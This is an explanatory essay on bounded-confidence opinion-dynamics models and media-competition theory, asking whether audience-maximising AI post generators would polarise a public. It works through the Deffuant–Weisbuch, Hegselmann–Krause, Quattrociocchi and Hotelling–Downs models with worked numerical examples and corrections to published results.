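# Do opinion models with competing media predict polarisation from AI systems that write posts to maximise audience?

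## Bounded confidence, audiences and the meanings of polarisation

Opinion dynamics is the study of how opinions in a population change as people influence one another. Researchers choose a simple rule for how a person responds to someone else's view, apply it many thousands of times on a computer, and look at where the opinions end up. Most of the early work concerned people talking to each other. Later models added sources, such as newspapers, broadcasters and social-media accounts, that send one message to many people at once. An AI system that writes posts is such a source. If its operator tunes it to win as many readers as possible, it starts to resemble the outlets in those models, which adjust their message to gain followers. Would competition between such systems polarise the public?

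Pursuing a large audience can increase or reduce polarisation. Suppose the public's opinions are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and people listen only to sources within 0.2 of their own view. A source at 0.5 reaches the 40% of the public between 0.3 and 0.7, and a source at 0.2 reaches the 40% between 0 and 0.4. If ten sources already sit at 0.5 and each reader follows only one, a newcomer attracts far more readers at 0.2. If readers follow as many sources as they like, the two positions are equally good, and if most of the public holds middling views, 0.5 attracts more. The sources also shift their readers' opinions, so their current posts affect their later audience. In a model published in 2014, which first circulated as *Influence of media on collective debates* (2013), opinions tend to converge when outlets copy the most popular outlet, and distant opinions persist when outlets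 move away from it.

### Two models of people who listen only to nearby views

That example assumes bounded confidence, which means that a person responds only to opinions within a fixed distance of their own. This distance, 0.2 in the example, is the tolerance, σ (much of the literature writes ε or d). Two groups independently presented models of this kind in 2000, as Lorenz recounts in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007).

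In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, people meet in random pairs. If two people are further apart than σ, nothing happens. Otherwise each moves part of the way towards the other:

x_i ← x_i + μ(x_j − x_i)  if |x_j − x_i| < σ

The same rule applies to person j with the labels swapped. Here x_i is person i's position on the scale, and μ, a number between 0 and 0.5, sets how far each person moves. At μ = 0.5 both move to the midpoint. In *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues had in mind European farmers deciding whether to take up greener practices under a new agricultural policy. The paper gives two readings of the cut-off. People with very different views may not bother to talk, because of incomprehension, conflicting interests or social pressure, or the cut-off may measure how unsure a person is, so that views outside the range of doubt have no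 influence.

Suppose μ is 0.3 and two people hold opinions of 0.40 and 0.60, which are 0.20 apart. If σ is 0.25, they are close enough to compromise, so one moves to 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.46 and the other to 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.54. This shrinks the gap to 0.08, and another meeting would cut it to 0.032. If σ is 0.15, they ignore each other and stay at 0.40 and 0.60 however often they meet. Only someone with a view between theirs could bring them closer.

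The pair's average opinion is 0.50 both before and after the compromise. Since this holds for every pair, the average opinion of the whole population never changes, as *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) explains. Without outside influence, a population following this rule can gather into one group or split into several, but it cannot shift as a whole towards one side.

In the Hegselmann–Krause model, everybody moves at each step to the average of all the opinions within σ of their own, including their own, instead of interacting in pairs. Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* describes, among other situations, a panel of experts who have to merge their estimates of a single number, such as the future size of the world population.

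The two models can produce different outcomes from the same starting opinions. For example, three people might hold opinions of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, with a tolerance σ of 0.12. Under Hegselmann–Krause, the outer two each average with the person in the middle, which gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. All three are now within tolerance of one another, so the next step brings them all to 0.50. Under Deffuant–Weisbuch with μ = 0.5, if the people at 0.40 and 0.50 meet first, both move to 0.45. The third person is then 0.15 away from both, which exceeds the tolerance, and stays at 0.60 permanently.

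### How many camps form without any media

Nearly all the standard results start from opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1. A chain of intermediate opinions then links any two people, but with a low tolerance the population still splits into separate groups, because the compromise rule amplifies small unevenness. Where opinions are slightly denser, people pull in their neighbours from both sides. These peaks grow, and the range between them empties until nobody is left to carry influence across. Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Redner, in *Bifurcations and Patterns in Compromise Processes*, modelled the density of opinions with an equation and found that the split begins at the ends of the scale and works inwards. This makes sense because a person at 0 has neighbours on one side only.

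The number of large clusters in the Deffuant–Weisbuch model is roughly the whole-number part of 1/(2σ), which gives five clusters at σ = 0.1, two at 0.2 and one at 0.3.

Studies give two figures for the tolerance, σ, at which consensus begins, and both are right because they differ only in whether they count a few people at the extremes who disagree with everyone else. Weisbuch and colleagues saw a single cluster above about 0.3, while Fortunato, in *Universality of the Threshold for Complete Consensus for the Opinion Dynamics*, puts the threshold at 0.5. In Ben-Naim and colleagues' calculation, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the big central cluster splits in two once σ falls to about 0.27, but tiny clusters appear near the extremes as soon as σ drops below 0.5. These can be some ten thousand times smaller than the large clusters, and simulations with few people often miss them. Near the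 split, the number of large clusters depends on chance. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization*, ran the basic model with 500 people and found that for σ between 0.25 and 0.3 some runs end in one cluster and others in two.

Fortunato gives a short argument for the figure of 0.5. The cluster nearest 0 gathers people from roughly 0 to σ, so it settles near σ/2. By symmetry, the cluster at the other end settles near 1 − σ/2. The distance between them is 1 − σ, which is less than σ exactly when σ exceeds 0.5. The two clusters are then within tolerance of each other and merge at the centre. Since no point on the scale is more than 0.5 from the centre, the merged cluster eventually collects everyone else. Fortunato does not offer this as a proof, but supports it with simulations. With 10,000 people who could all meet, almost no run ended in complete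 agreement below σ = 0.46, and every run did above 0.5. Placing people on a grid, on a random network or on a network with a few very well-connected members gave the same threshold.

For the Hegselmann–Krause model the threshold is lower, about 0.19 in Lorenz's computation, when everyone can hear everyone else. In a companion paper, *On the Consensus Threshold for the Opinion Dynamics of Krause-Hegselmann*, Fortunato conjectures that it rises to 0.5 if each person's number of contacts stays limited as the population grows. As tolerance falls, the population first splits into two camps, but Lorenz found a range of even lower tolerances at which it again reaches consensus, after a very long time.

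These thresholds depend on everybody having the same tolerance. Weisbuch and colleagues mixed 192 people of tolerance 0.2 with eight of tolerance 0.4. Two camps formed at first, as the rule of thumb predicts for 0.2, but they later merged because the eight more tolerant people kept compromising with both sides and slowly drew them together. The sharpness of the cut-off seems to matter less. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) points out that a sharp cut-off is an idealisation. A smooth curve can replace it, so that influence fades with distance, and Lorenz reports that earlier smooth versions gave much the same results.

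### What people mean by polarisation

Modellers in this tradition mostly count clusters, calling one cluster consensus, two polarisation and more than two fragmentation. In this usage the two clusters need not be far apart. Noorazar, Vixie and colleagues (2019), in *From classical to modern opinion dynamics*, define polarisation as two distinct groups "that are not necessarily at opposite extremes". Elsewhere the word covers more. Bramson, Grim and colleagues, in *Understanding Polarization*, distinguish nine phenomena called polarisation, and three of the distinctions people draw matter for AI-written posts.

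The spread of opinions is different from the number of camps, and it can fall when a public splits into two camps. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, reserve the word polarised for a public with most people near the extremes and few in the middle. One of the measures they discuss is the standard deviation of opinions, scaled so that full agreement scores 0 and a public with half its members at each end scores 1. An evenly spread public scores about 0.58. If that public settles into two equal clusters at 0.33 and 0.66 on an opinion scale from 0 to 1, which Weisbuch and colleagues give as typical positions, its score falls to 0.33, even though it has polarised by the count of camps.

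Averaging moves people inwards, so in both basic models the distance between the most extreme opinions can shrink or stay the same but never grow. A plain bounded-confidence model therefore cannot predict that a public will grow more extreme. To let opinions move beyond their starting range, a modeller has to add repulsion, a rule by which people move away from views they find too distant. Starnini and colleagues describe an early version by Jager and Amblard, in which people closer than one threshold compromise, people further apart than a second, larger threshold push each other away, and those in between do not influence each other.

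Affective polarisation is dislike of the other political side. It can rise while opinions on the issues stay the same, so researchers measure it separately. *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff, 2025) estimates both ideological and affective polarisation for 92 countries over 49 years. The basic models do not represent how people feel about one another. The refusal to compromise when opinions differ by more than σ could be read as a kind of hostility, but σ is a fixed input, so this hostility cannot increase during a run.

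Differences between sources are also distinct from differences between people. Political scientists distinguish elite polarisation, among politicians, activists and prominent journalists, from mass polarisation, among the general public, and Starnini and colleagues cite work suggesting that elites can be far apart while the public is not. Similarly, AI accounts on a platform could post only at 0.1 and 0.9 without moving any readers, so a study has to measure readers' opinions to know whether they changed. The two basic models have no sources. The usual way to add one, which Noorazar and colleagues adopt as their definition of media, is to insert a member of the population who has a direct link to everybody and never changes position. Such a source can influence people, but it cannot compete for them unless the modeller also adds a rule for how sources respond to the size of their audience.

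### Generators that maximise an audience

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in reply to a written instruction, called a prompt. An audience-maximising generator is an AI system, typically a language model with supporting software, that uses audience response either to choose which posts to publish or to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Response can mean clicks, likes, comments, shares or viewing time. The three main ways to build such a system differ in where they use the audience's response.

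An operator can select for reach without changing the language model, by trying several prompts and keeping those that led to the most widely read posts for the next round. *Learning to Make Friends* (2025) describes something close to this on a simulated platform, where language-model agents receive rewards that include the likes on their posts. The agents adapt to the rewards through the text they are given to work from, while their weights stay the same.

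Alternatively, the language model writes several drafts, a second model predicts how much engagement each would attract, and only the draft with the highest prediction is posted. The choice of draft can be no better than the predictions. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) compares asking a language model which headline people would click on with fine-tuning a model (training it further) on records of real clicks from randomised headline tests. Every model trained on clicks picked the winner of unseen headline pairs more accurately than every model that was only prompted. Engagement is also easier to predict in some settings than in others. In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025), a Portuguese-language model predicted the popularity of comments with 88% accuracy from their text alone. Among simulated AI agents in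 *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), the content of posts and the identity of the agent together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in comments per post.

The most thorough method is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring actions more likely. Here the score is engagement, either measured from real readers or predicted by another model. After enough rounds, the model writes engaging posts without anyone having to choose among drafts. A cruder method is to fine-tune the model on posts that have already done well. In the Brazilian study, a generator trained on the most-liked comments scored 7.25 on estimated engagement, against 2.20 for one trained on a random sample.

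In an opinion model, a source can adjust only its position. An AI generator can also change a post's length, tone or level of detail, and *Disentangling Models from Personas* found that length and style predicted engagement best. Opinion models don't cover a system that gains readers by writing more vividly at the same position, so they apply to AI generators only to the extent that engagement depends on a post's position. It apparently did in the Brazilian study, where comments generated to express belief in climate change scored 3.23 and those generated to express denial scored 1.91. Selection by likes would therefore have pushed a generator for that audience towards expressing belief.

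## A simulation of media that copy or oppose the most popular outlet

In *Opinion dynamics on interacting networks* (2014), Quattrociocchi, Caldarelli and Scala model media sources that respond to the size of each other's audiences. At every step, a source moves either towards or away from the most popular source it is linked to. The direction depends on the link's sign, which the modellers set before the run begins. The paper's two main results, convergence and lasting disagreement, come from runs that differ only in these signs.

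### The rules for people and for sources

People form one network and sources form another. Each person and source starts with a random opinion between 0 and 1. At each step, a person i picks a contact j at random and follows the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule, except that only i's opinion moves. This shifts the pair's average opinion, so the public's average can drift, unlike in the original model.

The person then picks one of the M sources at random and applies the same rule to its message, whose position is y_k:

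x_i ← x_i + μ(y_k − x_i)  if |y_k − x_i| < σ

Reading affects a source's audience but does not move the source. The audience, f_k, is the number of people who picked source k at this step and were within the tolerance σ of its message. With 10,000 people and ten sources, about 1,000 people pick each source at every step, whatever it publishes. If 40% of the public is within σ of a source's message, its expected audience is 400.

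Under this rule, a second source at the same position would also get 400 readers on average. Rivals can't take readers from each other by taking similar positions, because people choose sources at random. The model therefore lacks exclusive attention, the condition that a person who follows one source is lost to its rivals.

A table of links, J, records how the sources treat each other. An entry of 0 means that two sources have no link. Among the sources that k does have a link to, the one with the largest audience is k's leader, l. Source k then moves:

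y_k ← y_k + μJ_kl(y_l − y_k)  if |y_l − y_k| < σ_mm

The source moves towards its leader (imitation) if J_kl is +1 and away from it (an opposing link) if J_kl is −1. The quantity σ_mm is the sources' tolerance for each other. A final rule replaces any position below 0 with 0 and any position above 1 with 1.

### A leader at 0.50 and a rival at 0.70

Suppose the leader stays at 0.50, a rival starts at 0.70, μ is 0.3 and all tolerances are 1, so distance never prevents a reaction. At each step, the rival closes 30% of the gap if it imitates the leader, or widens the gap by 30% if it has an opposing link.

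| Step | Position when copying | Gap | Position when opposing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.140 | 0.760 | 0.260 |
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.098 | 0.838 | 0.338 |
| 3 | 0.569 | 0.069 | 0.939 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 0.548 | 0.048 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The fourth opposing step would move the rival to 1.071, so the last rule sets its position to 1. The copying rival never reaches the most popular outlet's position, but the gap is below 0.003 after a dozen steps.

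In the full model the leader also moves, because it reacts to the most popular of its own neighbours. With only two sources the audience would not matter, since each would be the other's only possible leader. If both moved at once under an opposing link, the gap between them would grow by 60% at each step, from 0.20 to 0.32 to 0.512.

A lower tolerance between sources stops the repulsion earlier. With σ_mm at 0.25, the rival would move from 0.70 to 0.76 and stay there, 0.26 from the leader. An opposing link can push a source to at most 1.3 times σ_mm from a fixed leader, unless the source started further away. Opposing links therefore have little effect when the public's tolerance is low and the sources' tolerance is equally low.

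Quattrociocchi and colleagues set the other tolerances to a common σ but give no value for σ_mm, the tolerance between media sources, so it's unclear whether σ_mm also equals σ. Their conclusion refers to keeping the σ values equal, which suggests that it does. But they also report that imitating sources always end up with the same message. If σ_mm equalled σ, then at σ = 0.05 two sources that started 0.3 apart could not imitate each other.

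The published text is also inconsistent about the ends of the scale. It describes the boundaries as periodic, joining 0 to 1 in a loop, on the grounds that fixed boundaries can drive opinions to the extremes. On a loop, the rival in the example would pass 1 and reappear at 0.071, below the leader it was moving away from. But the equations and the step-by-step algorithm hold it at 1. The earlier preprint, *Influence of media on collective debates*, has the same equations and doesn't mention periodic boundaries, so the simulations probably used fixed ends. If so, the fixed ends could have driven opinions to the extremes in the simulations.

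### When every source copies the leader

The simulations had 10,000 people on a scale-free network, in which a few people have very many contacts. Every run lasted 5,000 steps with μ at 0.3, and the authors averaged each result over 100 random starting states. For traditional media, they linked a small number of sources all to each other, but did not say how many. For online media, they used 10,000 sources, each linked to only some of the others.

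When the sources copy the most popular one, they all end up with the same message, and the number of sources affects only how long this takes. The public reaches full consensus at a tolerance of about 0.5. Fortunato found the same threshold without media, so copying does not make full consensus possible at a lower tolerance.

Sources that copy the most popular outlet do change how the public reaches agreement as tolerance rises. Quattrociocchi and colleagues measured the distance between the highest and lowest opinions in the population. Without media, this distance falls steeply near the threshold, but with copying sources it falls more gradually, especially when the sources are few. They call this a smoothing of the transition and interpret it as a kind of impasse, in which conversation amplifies the media's messages and delays agreement.

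The distance between the most extreme opinions exaggerates the effect of a few outliers. Fortunato observed that just below the threshold the main cluster can contain everyone except one person. If 9,999 people agree on 0.50 and one remains at 0.02, the distance is 0.48, the same as if half the public held each position. A gradual decline in this distance could therefore mean that media divided the public or that they left only a few people outside the main cluster.

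According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, the sources smooth the transition only if they converge before a dominant cluster of people forms. They then send a still-divided public one constant message. If a dominant cluster forms first, the sources have less influence on people's final opinions.

These two processes run at similar speeds in the simulations. A source that starts 0.5 from a fixed leader needs eleven steps to come within 0.01 of it, and in that time each person has eleven conversations, with the same μ. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* reports that in a model without media, μ mainly affects how long opinions take to settle, although very small values can also change the final clusters. In this model, the speed of the sources relative to the public could affect the outcome more directly, but the simulations used 0.3 for both.

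Pineda and Buendía (2014), in *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics*, studied how one constant message affects a divided public. They fixed a source at 1 and let people consult either the source or each other. If people consult only the source, everyone who started within σ of it moves to 1 and nobody else responds. With σ = 0.3, that is 30% of an evenly spread public. The message can reach further when people also talk to each other, because those who have moved part of the way towards it can bring others along. But for some fairly high tolerances, they found that a stronger message won a majority less often, because it pulled nearby people in so fast that they lost contact with everyone else. The same may happen when media that copy the most popular outlet converge early.

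Copying unifies the public more clearly when tolerance is low. With many sources and σ between about 0.05 and 0.10, the public ended in two clusters. Without media, the rule of thumb 1/(2σ) predicts ten large clusters at σ = 0.05 and five at 0.10. The paper doesn't explain why only two remain, but presumably some readers' opinions move with the sources as the sources converge.

Above a tolerance of 0.5, the public would have agreed even if outlets had not copied the most popular one. Below 0.10, copying reduces the number of camps but leaves two, which counts as polarisation in these models.

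### When half the links are opposing

For the competitive case the authors made half of the links between sources negative and changed nothing else. They then counted clusters with a quantity called localisation, L. To calculate it, they divided the opinion scale into many small bins and took w_i to be the share of people in bin i. The printed formula is

L = (Σ w_i²)² / Σ w_i⁴

Quattrociocchi and colleagues interpret L as 1 for consensus and about 1/N for N equal clusters, but the printed formula gives N for N equal clusters. With two equal clusters, the shares are 0.5 and 0.5, so the numerator is (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.25, the denominator is 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125, and L is 2 instead of 0.5. The formula cannot give a value below 1, yet all their reported values are between 0 and 1. Inverting the fraction gives the right answer, so this looks like a printing error in both versions of the paper,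 and it need not affect the results.

Even the corrected L has limits as a measure of polarisation. Small groups barely affect it, so a public split 90 to 10 scores 0.98, almost the same as full consensus. It also doesn't measure the distance between camps, so two camps at 0.45 and 0.55 score the same as two at 0 and 1. Averaging over 100 runs hides differences between runs. A mean of 0.5 could come from two equal clusters in every run, or from a third of the runs ending in consensus and the rest in four clusters.

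With opposing links, L is low at low tolerance, rises to a peak, and falls again before σ reaches 1. The public never reaches consensus. At low tolerance, opinions fragment as they do without media. At high tolerance, people respond to nearly every message, and those messages conflict. At σ = 1, where everyone can influence everyone, the average number of peaks in the opinion distribution stays steady, but the peaks keep moving and individuals keep changing their minds.

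The pattern was much the same with 10,000 sources, but the effects were more extreme. Linking the sources through a scale-free network or through small-world networks (in which most links are local and a few are long-distance) made little difference. Networks with more tightly knit groups produced a slightly broader range of opinions.

At σ = 1, the rules produce two groups whose members keep switching, rather than the two separate camps that the word "polarised" suggests. Suppose half the sources stay at 0 and half stay at 1. At each step, a person moves 30% of the way towards a random contact and then 30% of the way towards a random source. In a large population, this leads to two broad peaks, centred on 0.35 and 0.65. People who have just read a source at 0 form the lower peak, and people who have just read a source at 1 form the upper one. Because each person picks a source at random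 at every step, about half the members of each peak cross to the other at the next step.

This public is less divided than it was at the start, when opinions were evenly spread. Its scaled standard deviation fell from 0.58 to about 0.35.

The outcome changes if people are loyal to a source. When half the public has a permanent habit of reading sources at 0 and the other half has a habit of reading sources at 1, the peaks settle around 0.21 and 0.79, people stay in their own camp, and the score rises to about 0.61, even though people still talk to random contacts from both halves. Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge that real people choose media that suit their opinions, but they expect this to change only how long the model takes to converge. In this example, it determines whether lasting camps form.

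### Why averaging cannot widen the range of opinions

Neither the conversations nor the reading in this model can push people beyond the positions already present. Let a be the lowest position held by any person or source, and b the highest. When a person at x responds to a contact or a message at z, the new opinion is

(1 − μ)x + μz

Since x and z are both at least a, and μ is between 0 and 1, the result is at least (1 − μ)a + μa = a and, by the same argument, at most b. Tolerance doesn't affect these bounds, because it only determines whether the step happens. A source that copies its leader follows the same formula, so under imitation the range covered by people and sources together can shrink but not grow.

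The argument fails for an opposing link, because the source's new position, (1 + μ)y − μy_l, gives y_l a negative weight and so is not an average. The rival at 0.70 moves to 1.3 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.76, which lies outside the interval between the two sources. Even in the competitive case, people still only average their opinions with those they read, so the range of the public's opinions can widen only if a source lies beyond it. Suppose everyone is between 0.3 and 0.7 and a source moves to 0.9. A person at 0.60 with a tolerance above 0.3 moves to 0.69 after reading the source once and to 0.753 after reading it again, which is beyond the public's original range.

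In the 2014 simulations, the range of opinions could hardly widen at the start, because 10,000 random opinions between 0 and 1 typically run from about 0.0001 to about 0.9999. The range can widen only after it has narrowed. Much of the lasting disagreement in the model was therefore there from the beginning, and the sources kept it from disappearing.

A public can also become more divided while its range of opinion shrinks. In one example with σ = 0.4, opinions start evenly spread from 0 to 1, two sources stay fixed at 0.1 and 0.9, and people read but do not talk. Everyone below 0.5 responds only to the source at 0.1 and ends there, and everyone above 0.5 ends at 0.9. The range falls from 1 to 0.8, while the score for division rises from 0.58 to 0.8. People at the extremes move inwards, but many more in the middle move outwards.

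*The Bounded Confidence Model Of Opinion Dynamics* (2010) proves that the standard deviation of opinions never increases when people only talk to each other and both partners compromise. In the 2014 model only one partner moves, so small increases are possible. For example, if nine people are at 0.50 and one is at 0.70, and one of the nine moves to 0.56, the standard deviation rises from 0.0600 to 0.0607.

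The sources at 0.1 and 0.9 divided the public just by staying where they were, without an opposing link. Similarly, according to a mathematical note in the preprint, if fixed sources are all more than σ apart and each person already agrees with one of them, nothing in the model will bring people together. Sources have to stay apart to keep the public divided, and opposing links are one of several ways to keep them apart.

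### What separates the sources

The sources in this model converge when all the links are positive, but not when the modellers make half the links negative. In both cases, the sources count followers in the same way and react to the same kind of leader, so seeking an audience does not itself separate them.

At σ = 1, where the failure to agree is most surprising, a source's audience size does not depend on what it publishes. Everyone is within tolerance of every message, so the audience is the number of people who happened to pick that source. With 10,000 people and ten sources, this is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30. Chance therefore determines which source is most popular at each step. Chance also strongly affects audience size at lower tolerances when there are 10,000 sources, because each source then gets only one visit per step on average, with 37% getting none and about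 2% getting four or more.

An opposing link can also make a source lose readers. Suppose the public is evenly spread, everyone's tolerance is 0.2 (including the sources'), and a source at 0.80 has an opposing link to a leader at 0.70. The source starts within reach of everyone from 0.60 to 1, or 40% of the public. The link pushes it to 0.83, then 0.869, then 0.92, where it is within reach of only 28%. A source trying to keep its audience would have stayed at 0.80, but under this rule sources don't compare the audiences they could win at different positions. Models in which sources choose their own best position can test whether competition for readers is enough to keep them apart.

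Quattrociocchi and colleagues explain the negative links as the behaviour of outlets that want to keep a segmented audience and follow an editorial line. That is a reasonable description of some media, but it is an assumption in the model, and the lasting disagreement follows from it.

Other models produce similar behaviour without an audience, using friendly and hostile links between people. *Structural balance in complex networks*, a 2026 review, covers models in which the pattern of these links in a fixed network affects how far opinions polarise. In *The Evolution of Beliefs over Signed Social Networks*, Shi, Proutiere and colleagues (2013) modelled people whose opinions move towards those of their friends and away from those of their enemies, on a scale with fixed ends. They proved that if the network consists of two groups, with friendly links inside each and hostile links between them,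 strong enough repulsion sends the groups to opposite ends of the scale. In their simulations, a modest repulsion of 0.2 did this in around 300 steps.

If friendly links connect everybody, no such division into hostile groups exists, and strong repulsion instead makes each person swing between the two ends indefinitely. That resembles the unsettled state that Quattrociocchi and colleagues saw at σ = 1, where the signs of the links probably didn't fit such a division either, and a source often had an opposing link to an ally of its ally. If a coin toss decides the sign of every link among ten fully connected sources, the chance that the signs fit a division into two hostile groups (or leave everyone friendly) is about one in 70 billion. Two partisan blocs of media would have a much more orderly pattern of links and, by Shi and colleagues' result, would be more likely to settle at the ends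 of the scale.

Repulsion doesn't always prevent agreement, though. Shi, Altafini and Baras (2017), in *Dynamics over Signed Networks*, review a model in which everyone responds to all their neighbours at once. If friendly links alone connect the whole network, opinions still reach consensus when repulsion is below a critical strength. If friendly links leave the network in separate parts, a single repelling link of any strength drives opinions apart from almost any starting point. (They call this the repelling rule, and use "opposing" for a rule that draws people towards the mirror image of a neighbour's view.) In the 2014 model, repulsion always has the same strength as attraction, and the reported results cover only two shares of negative links, none and half. There could be a threshold between the two, but these results can't show where.

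The earlier *Mass media and repulsive interactions in continuous-opinion dynamics* (Vaz Martins, Pineda and Toral, 2010) does vary the share of negative links, but places them between people rather than sources. People with a tolerance of 0.1 periodically receive a fixed message. When few links are negative, people form separate groups, most of them too far from the message to respond. Once about 30% of the links are negative, the groups lose cohesion and people's opinions wander across the scale, so each person eventually comes close enough to respond. If the message is frequent enough, the whole public can then gather around it, whether it is moderate or extreme. The ±1 rule can therefore produce consensus when applied between people, although it prevents consensus when applied between sources.

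Quattrociocchi and colleagues did not fit their model to data, leaving that for later work with records from social platforms. They set the share at one half for simplicity. Their simulations therefore don't estimate how often or how far real outlets move away from a more popular rival.

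## Theory of sources that choose their own position

A source in the 2014 model reacts to its most popular neighbour without comparing the audiences it could win at other positions. Since the 1920s, economists have modelled competitors that do make this comparison, mostly shops, broadcasters and political candidates. Each competitor takes the position that attracts the most people, given where its rivals are. An arrangement is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if no competitor can gain by moving alone. Whether competitors cluster or spread out depends largely on whether they can take each other's customers.

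### Copying the leader is not maximising

Suppose 80 people hold an opinion of 0.30 and 20 people hold 0.70, everyone's tolerance is 0.15, and for now nobody's opinion changes. The most popular source is at 0.30. Another source starts at 0.70 and copies it by closing 30% of the gap at each step. It first moves to 0.58, where it still reaches the 20 people at 0.70. It then moves to 0.496, where it reaches nobody, and then to 0.437, where it reaches the 80 people at 0.30. A source that maximised its audience would go straight to 0.30.

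If all the sources start between 0.6 and 0.8, copying keeps them there, and the 80 people at 0.30 never see a message they would accept.

In the 2014 model, people pick sources at random and rivals can't take each other's readers. With ten sources and the 100 people above, a source at 0.30 averages eight readers per step and a source at 0.70 averages two. These averages stay the same even if all ten sources are at 0.30, so every source that maximises its audience would choose the majority and none would serve the minority.

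Outlets in this model therefore gain nothing by keeping a segmented audience, which is the motive Quattrociocchi and colleagues give for opposing links. In a mathematical note, *Influence of media on collective debates* even finds the most popular message by multiplying the number of people within reach by the density of sources already publishing it, which makes a position look more attractive when more sources already occupy it.

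### One reader, one source

The calculation changes if attention is exclusive, so that each of the 100 people follows just one source, picked at random from those within tolerance. Sources arrive one at a time, and all the earlier ones are at 0.30.

| Newcomer | Readers if it joins the others at 0.30 | Readers if it goes to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 20 |
| Second | 40 | 20 |
| Third | 26.7 | 20 |
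| Fourth | 20 | 20 |
| Fifth | 16 | 20 |

The first three sources choose the majority. The fourth would get the same number of readers in either place, and if it joins the majority, the fifth gets more readers with the minority. Ten sources would settle with eight at 0.30 and two at 0.70, each with ten readers. A source that then moved from the majority to the minority would get 6.7 readers, and one that moved the other way would get 8.9.

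The economist Peter Steiner used this kind of reasoning in 1952 to explain why competing radio stations duplicate popular programmes and neglect smaller tastes. Spitzer's *Television Duopoly in Small Markets and Diversity of the Airwaves* applies it to the political slant of local television news. In the main example, 700 viewers want moderate news, 150 want liberal news and 150 want conservative news. Three competing stations all choose moderate news, because a third of the moderate audience is 233 viewers, more than the 150 who want either alternative.

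If one company owns two of the three stations, however, two moderate newscasts would bring it 467 viewers, while one moderate and one liberal newscast would bring it 350 + 150 = 500. The company therefore gives its stations different positions so that they don't take viewers from each other. With few sources, competition can produce less variety than common ownership.

The outcome also depends on the tolerance σ. If σ is 0.25 in the example with 100 people, a single source at 0.50 reaches all 100, because both groups are only 0.20 away. If readers also move towards what they read, as in the bounded-confidence models, one reading with μ = 0.3 shifts the groups to 0.36 and 0.64, and further readings bring them together at 0.50.

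With several sources, the outcome depends on how people choose among the messages they would accept. If they choose at random, each of n sources at 0.50 gets 100/n readers. A source that moved to 0.30 would get 80/n, so all of them stay in the middle. But if people choose the closest source, one of two sources at 0.50 can move to 0.49 and get all 80 readers in the majority at 0.30. The other source then does better by moving even closer to the majority. Both end up at 0.30 with 40 readers each, and the 20 people at 0.70 accept neither. If the sources move faster than readers change their minds, competition prevents the agreement that a single source would have produced.

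### Hotelling, Downs and people who drop out

The idea that people choose the closest option comes from Harold Hotelling's 1929 work on competing sellers. Anthony Downs later applied it to political parties. In the basic version, people have no tolerance limit, so everyone picks the closer of the two competitors, however far away it is.

Suppose opinions are evenly spread and two sources are at 0.30 and 0.60. The dividing line is halfway between them, at 0.45, so the source at 0.60 gets 55% of the public. By moving to 0.31, it would get 69.5%. The other source can then move past it, and they stop moving only when both are at 0.50. If opinions are unevenly spread, both sources move to the median, which has half the public on each side. Wolf and Meir (2026) state in *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model* that this is the only possible equilibrium when everybody votes. The median isn't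 necessarily a compromise, since it is 0.30 in the example with 80 people at 0.30.

Convergence also depends on having only two competitors. If three sources share the centre of an evenly spread public, each gets a third, and any of them could get almost half by moving slightly to one side. Four sources can settle in two pairs, at 0.25 and 0.75. For more than five, *Fault-Tolerant Hotelling Games* (2018) gives the known result that infinitely many arrangements are stable, with the outermost sources always paired with their neighbours. Several sources can therefore spread out even when readers will accept a source at any distance, provided that each reader chooses the closest one.

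Hotelling also recognised that if distant customers stopped buying, the second seller would "choose a location at some distance from A", a remark quoted in *A blue sky bifurcation in the dynamics of political candidates* (2023). The paper proves a version of this for elections, in which a candidate no longer benefits from moving right up to the other if voters are sufficiently unwilling to support a distant candidate.

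To see why, suppose an evenly spread public has a fixed tolerance of σ = 0.3 and two sources are both at 0.50. Together they reach everyone from 0.20 to 0.80, so each gets 30% of the public. If one moves to 0.40, it reaches everyone from 0.10 to the new dividing line at 0.45, which is 35%. It gains 10% of the public at the outer edge and loses only 5% in the middle. Its audience keeps growing as it moves outwards until, at 0.30, it reaches everyone at its end of the scale. Its rival stops at 0.70 for the same reason, and each then has half the public.

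More generally, for σ between 0.25 and 0.5, the two sources settle at σ and 1 − σ. Below 0.25, they can avoid overlapping. At 0.5 or above, a source at the centre reaches everyone, so both stay there. 0.5 is also Fortunato's threshold for complete consensus without media.

If people follow only the closest source and move towards it, the two sources divide the public much as the fixed sources at 0.1 and 0.9 did earlier. Here the sources stay apart because neither can gain by moving. With σ at 0.3, everyone below 0.50 moves to 0.30 and everyone above moves to 0.70, which leaves two camps too far apart to influence each other. Without media, the same public would usually form one large cluster, or occasionally two. The split assumes that reading moves people towards their source faster than conversation mixes them. If σ is above one third, the sources are less than σ apart, so conversation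 could still reunite the camps. With σ at 0.3, the split also lowers the scaled standard deviation from 0.58 to 0.40.

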